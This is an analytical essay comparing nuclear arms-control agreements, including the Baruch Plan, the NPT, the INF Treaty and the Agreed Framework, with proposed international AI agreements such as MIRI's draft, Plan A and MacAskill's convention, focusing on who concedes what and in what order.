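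Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The treaty's terms were unequal, since five countries could keep their bombs while the other parties agreed not to acquire any. This suggests that terms need to be roughly equal only between the strongest rivals. The treaty also came 22 years after Baruch's speech. If AI research compounds, the wait for a similar balance could last until the most dangerous period is over.

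A second lesson, nearly the opposite, is not to rely on talks with a rival that is racing. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, one risk of negotiation was that talks could have slowed the American programme and let the Soviet Union catch up. Some Americans at the time drew a much harsher conclusion. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

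The record supports the distrust but not the conclusion that talking was dangerous. Stalin was racing throughout the negotiations, but so was the United States, and its production troubles in 1946 were technical. The Soviet programme got its help from outside the talks. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the British team, passed it secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of the Smyth report in Russian. Groves had supported the report's publication, believing it would be of little use to the Soviets. Stopping work during the talks would have set the United States back. A pause during AI negotiations could be a far greater setback, which is a reason to be careful about pausing but not about negotiating.

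ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, compares the Baruch Plan with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led to limits on missile launchers in the 1970s, in *Cold War to Code War* (2024). The paper proposes starting with two partial measures, shared technical standards and outside audits of AI systems, and using the trust these create to reach a more ambitious agreement.

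SALT is good evidence that enemies can agree on something small, but weaker evidence that small agreements eventually lead to large ones. ControlAI acknowledges that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals and that deeper cuts came only decades later. When they negotiated SALT, the two sides also had satellites and roughly equal forces, unlike in 1946. Neither government seriously offered a partial measure in 1946, so that year's failure cannot show whether one would have worked. ControlAI is less convincing when it calls the surrender of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic". Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have given up the secrecy that hid its plants from American bombers. An audit of an AI company could likewise expose methods that a rival would use, so even a partial measure can involve a large concession.

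The last lesson is that a dangerous technology needs a strong central authority. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. They argue that new technologies may need solutions on that scale, but acknowledge how much sovereignty states would lose. Hatz thinks such proposals are useful partly because people took the original seriously in 1946, which makes it easier to discuss something equally bold today.

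Of the lessons from 1946, international ownership is the least supported as a guide to what a rival will accept. Gromyko rejected it outright, and would have done so whoever had to move first. The technical argument for an international authority has held up better. Lilienthal's board saw that lawful atomic work was hard to tell from unlawful work, and the same difficulty arises when one set of chips can serve customers by day and automate research by night. If only the authority were allowed to do automated research, violations would be easier to recognise. But to create the authority, the leader would have to hand over its most valuable research, the rival would have to open its laboratories, and the two would have to agree on which came first.

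## Other ways of ordering the steps

In 1946 each government asked the other to make its main concession first. Diplomats later tried several other arrangements for nuclear weapons, and researchers have drafted some for AI.

### Balance at every stage, 1961

On 20 September 1961 John McCloy, for the United States, and Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, issued a joint statement of principles for talks on complete disarmament. One principle, which directly addressed the dispute of 1946, was that governments should balance the steps so that no state could gain a military advantage at any stage. The two men also agreed that each stage should have a time limit, and that the next should not start until the parties had confirmed that the last was complete and that the inspectors for the next were ready.

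The General Assembly welcomed the principles, but they settled little. In the spring of 1962 each government produced a draft treaty that it considered balanced. The Soviet draft would have abolished all missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, which would have left the United States without its nuclear deterrent while large armies remained in Europe. The American draft would have cut these delivery systems by 30% in the first three years, and inspectors would have travelled around the Soviet Union while the United States still had most of its weapons. The two sides had no agreed way to measure advantage, so they could not apply a rule against gaining one.

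They also disagreed about what inspectors could count. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept as well as the ones it destroyed, since watching a country destroy a hundred missiles doesn't reveal how many it has left. Zorin called this legalised espionage, and they left the point out of the joint statement. The American draft of 1962 included a way for the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy in stages, which had been hard to arrange in 1946. Each country would split its territory into zones, and the other side would choose which ones to open, with more opened as disarmament went on.

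Gromyko, by then foreign minister, also made a concession in September 1962, when he said both countries could keep a small number of missiles through the second stage. But the talks never produced a treaty on complete disarmament, so neither side gave anything up and the principle went untested.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the strongest evidence that an agreement can succeed by binding others first. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is bound as soon as it joins by a promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must then negotiate an inspection agreement with the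 International Atomic Energy Agency.

The five nuclear-weapon states gave up much less. They promised not to hand weapons to anyone else or help other countries make them. Their own weapons are covered by Article VI, which commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but, like Baruch's offer, sets no deadline. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 had no such article. The two governments added it the following January, after countries without bombs complained that the duties were one-sided.

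The most valuable thing countries received in return for accepting these terms was probably each other's restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A country that gave up the bomb under the treaty had less reason to fear that its neighbours would build one, whether or not the superpowers disarmed.

The treaty also promised help with civilian nuclear power. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so in December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors. The United States gave up little, because the offer excluded anything with a direct bearing on national security. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States also said they would seek immediate Security Council action if a treaty member without nuclear weapons was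 attacked or threatened with them. Since each of the three could veto such action, American allies had better reason to rely on their alliances than on this pledge.

The bound states, like other members, can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. Several governments, including Italy's, had objected to a permanent commitment, so the treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it.

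Most of the countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no weapons programme and gave up only the option of starting one. Among the harder cases, Sweden, which had done weapons research, ratified in 1970, while West Germany and Italy waited until 1975 and Japan until 1976. By then they could see who else had joined. The United States also put pressure on allies such as South Korea, which ratified in 1975.

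The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea joined and later left. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they checked only the sites Iraq declared. Critics had found the same weakness in the Soviet control proposals of 1947. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

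The complaint about disarmament has persisted. By common estimates, the world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to around 12,000. The nuclear-weapon states point to this reduction and read Article VI as a duty to negotiate, with no deadline. But most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes concluding the negotiations. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

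The states without bombs had one large concession left to withhold, their agreement to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. In return they received stronger reviews and a programme of disarmament measures that called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished the test ban treaty on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. In terms of the worked example, the bound states gave up their last slice for a promise that the other side only partly kept. Most have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway, presumably because they still benefit from their neighbours' restraint.

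This success is weaker evidence for a rival-first order than it looks, because the treaty did not ask the main rival of the United States to accept limits first. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty, partly to keep West Germany from ever having nuclear weapons, and kept its own. France and China, which also had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992 and kept their weapons when they joined. Asking the Soviet Union to join as a state without bombs would have been a harsher demand than Baruch's.

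A similar bargain for AI might let the United States and China bind everyone else. Hatz describes O'Keefe's proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stayed out. This could work even if poorer states resented it, but it would not settle which of the two powers had to stop first. It would also need to be much stricter than the NPT. Several countries have built bombs outside that treaty, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one country building a superintelligence outside an AI agreement could be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

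### Inspection and destruction on one timetable

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, with both countries taking each step at nearly the same time. They exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles at the signing. Inspectors checked this data between 30 and 90 days after the treaty entered into force in June 1988. Each country then destroyed its missiles while the other's inspectors watched. They had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest.

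An intermediate limit kept the two sides' arsenals close in size near the end. After 29 months, neither side could have longer-range missiles carrying more than 200 warheads in total. The Soviet Union started with far more missiles, so it had to give up more before both sides went to zero. By mid-1991 it had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States had destroyed 846.

If either side had stopped halfway, the other would have noticed quickly and could have stopped as well, with only a small loss. Missiles are easy to divide into batches, and both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. They could also remove the warheads before destroying the missiles, and keep the warheads. The last step therefore required them to give up little, whereas the 1946 plans had required the United States to give up its last bomb.

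Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking the treaty with a new missile, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. The timetable had brought both sides to zero, but it could not keep them there after inspections ended.

### North Korea and the unfinished reactors

The United States and North Korea tried smaller reciprocal steps in their Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant within a month, under international inspection. The United States would arrange for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and for two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. Both countries promised to move towards normal relations.

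North Korea's hardest steps came much later. The country did not have to account fully for the plutonium it might already have made until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before it received the key nuclear components. It would finish dismantling its old reactors only when both new ones were ready.

The schedule soon slipped. Oil deliveries were sometimes late, the United States was slow to ease sanctions, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. North Korea meanwhile sought equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. American officials confronted it that October, and the arrangement collapsed within months. The United States and its partners stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006.

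The framework stopped plutonium production at the main North Korean site for eight years. But by 2002 most of what each side had given was small or easy to reverse, and the large steps depended on the reactors. A partly built reactor generates no electricity, so the American side could not deliver its part in stages. North Korea had also kept its spent fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Once it decided to stop cooperating, it could resume almost where it had left off.

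### Three designs for AI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence. In July 2026, Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario built around a recommendation they call Plan A. MacAskill's short note *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) proposes that governments meet when AI research begins to accelerate sharply.

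| Design | Declaring computing power | Verification | Limits on research | The country ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Within 120 days, largest clusters first | Inspectors go to the largest data centres on the first day | Apply from the start | Stops together with its rival |
| AI Futures Project | Early, by both sides | Both sides audit each other's data centres | Training pauses, then resumes under a shared ceiling | Gives up its lead in exchange for a slower, safer race |
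| MacAskill | No schedule | Other countries must show that they have paused | One-month pause, then whatever the meeting agrees | Promises in advance to pause, and hosts the meeting |

### A halt for everyone at once

Scher and colleagues' draft would require the United States, China and every other member to stop training large models on the same day. Nobody could use more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) calculations to train a model, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. Members would have to report training runs above a hundredth of that limit, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve them. The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

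Clusters of chips would come under control in order of size, measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip. A cluster of 10,000 could reach the training limit in 1.2 days, so inspectors would go to clusters of that size or larger on the first day. A cluster of 1,000 would need almost 12 days, and governments would register it by day 10. A cluster of 100 would need 117 days, and governments would register it by day 100. This order is sensible because in most cases the inspectors would arrive before the owner could complete a forbidden run. The largest clusters are the exception, because 100,000 chips could reach the limit in under three hours.

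The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. One article gives members 120 days to move every cluster above 16 chips into declared facilities, but the implementation plan leaves registering clusters of about 16 chips until the second year. The delay would matter little, because 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But people could still use existing models under the agreement, so the country with the better ones would keep some advantage at first. The agreement would stop that advantage from growing, which is probably what the country behind wants most.

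The draft would let the United States and China each veto a special inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, a problem Baruch would have recognised. The two countries would govern the agreement through a council that acts by consensus, and the council would have to approve any such inspection. To compensate, the draft lets both run their own intelligence efforts and allows members to take "Protective Actions" against a country building superintelligence, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. In 1946 Wallace similarly expected the other signatories to act on their own if one broke the treaty.

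A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. These terms are much stricter than the NPT's, which require only three months' notice. They might work against a small country, but if the United States or China refused to hand over its chips, the other countries would have to either accept the refusal or risk a war.

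The draft argues against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous and governments may build secret data centres in the meantime. It also argues that voluntary registration of chips would fail because each superpower would assume that the other was hiding some. It gives more weight to the worry that a country could break out quickly if everyone kept their chips. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but the draft instead proposes relying on inspection and enforcement, to preserve the useful things people do with AI.

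They also concede that governments are not yet worried enough to sign, so an appendix sketches a gradual route as one possibility, not a recommendation. It starts with joint declarations and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later, the two governments would exchange confidential data on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs, and then test ways of checking how chips are used. These early steps would build habits of cooperation without requiring either country to give up much. But the ban on large training runs comes only with the full agreement, so the early steps would provide little evidence of whether either country was willing to accept it.

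### Plan A

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. First, each country declares its computing power, and everyone pauses new training but continues to run existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the plan calls "Total Research Transparency". Companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, but would keep the trained weights secret.

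In the plan Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and then locate the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the plan's estimate). They would move the chips to data centres that the other side could audit. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare, so an early pause would depend on cruder checks unless work on the equipment began before the deal. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan puts the initial cost of the hardware in the single-digit billions. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

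From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. In the middle of the decade, they would hold the limit at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The leader would deliberately give up its lead, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with help from the published research. According to Alexander, the reasoning behind the plan is that China would agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The scenario assumes that the United States acts wisely, so it is of little use for predicting whether the leading country would accept.

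*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, doubts that China would see things this way. China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would ruin it. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker, but the United States would become more eager for one. In general, he wrote, the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The reply is fair, but it means that each country could want a deal at some point without both ever wanting one at the same time. The best time for a deal might be when neither is confident of winning.

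The same post criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to ban a risky technique. The plan's author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that transparency with case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. Friedman's deeper objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but not why it should keep following the rules as relative power changes.

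Under the plan, each country's new data centres would serve as hostages. China would build its data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could most easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep them out of the other's hands. The plan's name for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The critical post points out that a country could also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for instance because its rival's economy depended more on AI. There would also be no signal of a broken deal as clear as a missile launch.

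Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so research could accelerate much faster if the deal failed. Davidson adds that a country that broke the agreement could immediately use all the techniques others had published but agreed not to apply, and that more and more companies could do the same.

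*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, defends building more computing power under a deal, provided that governments prepare in advance for its collapse. The team wants to move quickly mainly because treaties don't last and somebody may be cheating. According to a reply from the team in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project using hidden chips would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. Even that might be enough, given time. The team prefers Plan A to a long halt for the same reasons, though one member called the halt a serious proposal that might even be better, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. The group now also wants the United States to pause before any deal exists.

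### A pause that the leader promises in advance

MacAskill asks for much less in a note that Forethought published as unfinished work. A panel of experts would decide when an "intelligence explosion" had begun, meaning a rapid acceleration in AI and other technology. The United States would promise in advance that it would then pause frontier AI development for one month and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The convention would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and other questions, but the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

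This is a very mild leader-first order. If other countries refused to pause, the United States would lose a month and those countries would lose their seats at the convention. The note includes no method for declaring computing power or verifying the pause, and it leaves limits on research to the treaties.

MacAskill considers the objection that a country in the lead would rather keep going than pause. He responds that a pause would make theft, supply cut-offs and even a pre-emptive attack less likely, and that political leaders may be nervous about what is coming. He admits that the plan might fail if the leading country were only a few months ahead. That is now a real problem, since on the shortest recent estimate a month would use up about a third of the American lead.

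A harder objection is that the treaties would have no force because the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill answers that it might choose to comply anyway, and that the convention could include guarantees, such as making further development an international project. Under the first answer, other countries would have to trust the United States when it needs them least. The second answer is better, but only if the project starts before the American lead becomes decisive.

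A promise made years ahead may be easier to get. A commenter on the note observed that countries that don't expect an intelligence explosion might agree to large concessions because they think they will never have to make them. For the same reason, they might try to get out of the promise when the time came.

### Which concession comes last

In the worked example, a country completes its last step only if the finished system is worth at least as much to it as what it gives up in that step. At first sight, Scher and colleagues' draft does well on this test, because the last thing a country hands over is a cluster of only about 16 chips. Both sides make the large concession, halting frontier training, on the first day. Governments could divide that concession by lowering the training limit in several steps, but the draft imposes the final limit immediately.

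A halt, however, requires each country to make the concession again every day, possibly for decades. A country will do so only while it values another day of safety more than a head start. The ban on research helps keep that head start from becoming more tempting. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, without the ban, a country could do with a small hidden cluster what had needed one nine times larger two years before. Eventually the halt would end, and somebody would build the first superintelligence. The draft suggests that a globally monitored project might do so, but the two countries would still have to agree on who controlled it, and that concession may be the largest and the hardest to divide.

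Plan A divides its middle steps well, because the two countries raise the ceiling together and neither gets far ahead by stopping after one increase. But the United States cannot take back its algorithms once its companies have published them, so it would be making a large concession early. It would still keep its advantage in computing power. China would therefore still have something to gain from American restraint, which can keep a lopsided schedule from collapsing.

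The hostages change the calculation more than the order does. In the worked example's single exchange, the second mover was better off by 7 if it took the benefit and stopped. If it also lost data centres worth more than 7 by stopping, it would complete the deal. But the two countries would have to build those data centres first, so the hostages would offer no protection during the early declarations and the pause. Their value would also have to grow as fast as the temptation to break the deal, and Davidson's objection is a reason to doubt that it would.

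In Plan A's final concession, around 2040, governments would give their AI systems the final say over such things as the launch of nuclear weapons, once they were certain that the systems were safe. They could perhaps hand over one type of weapon at a time, but a country that still controlled a few missiles after its rival had handed over everything would have a great advantage. The hostages might not be enough to prevent this, since a government could decide that its last missiles were worth more than all its data centres.
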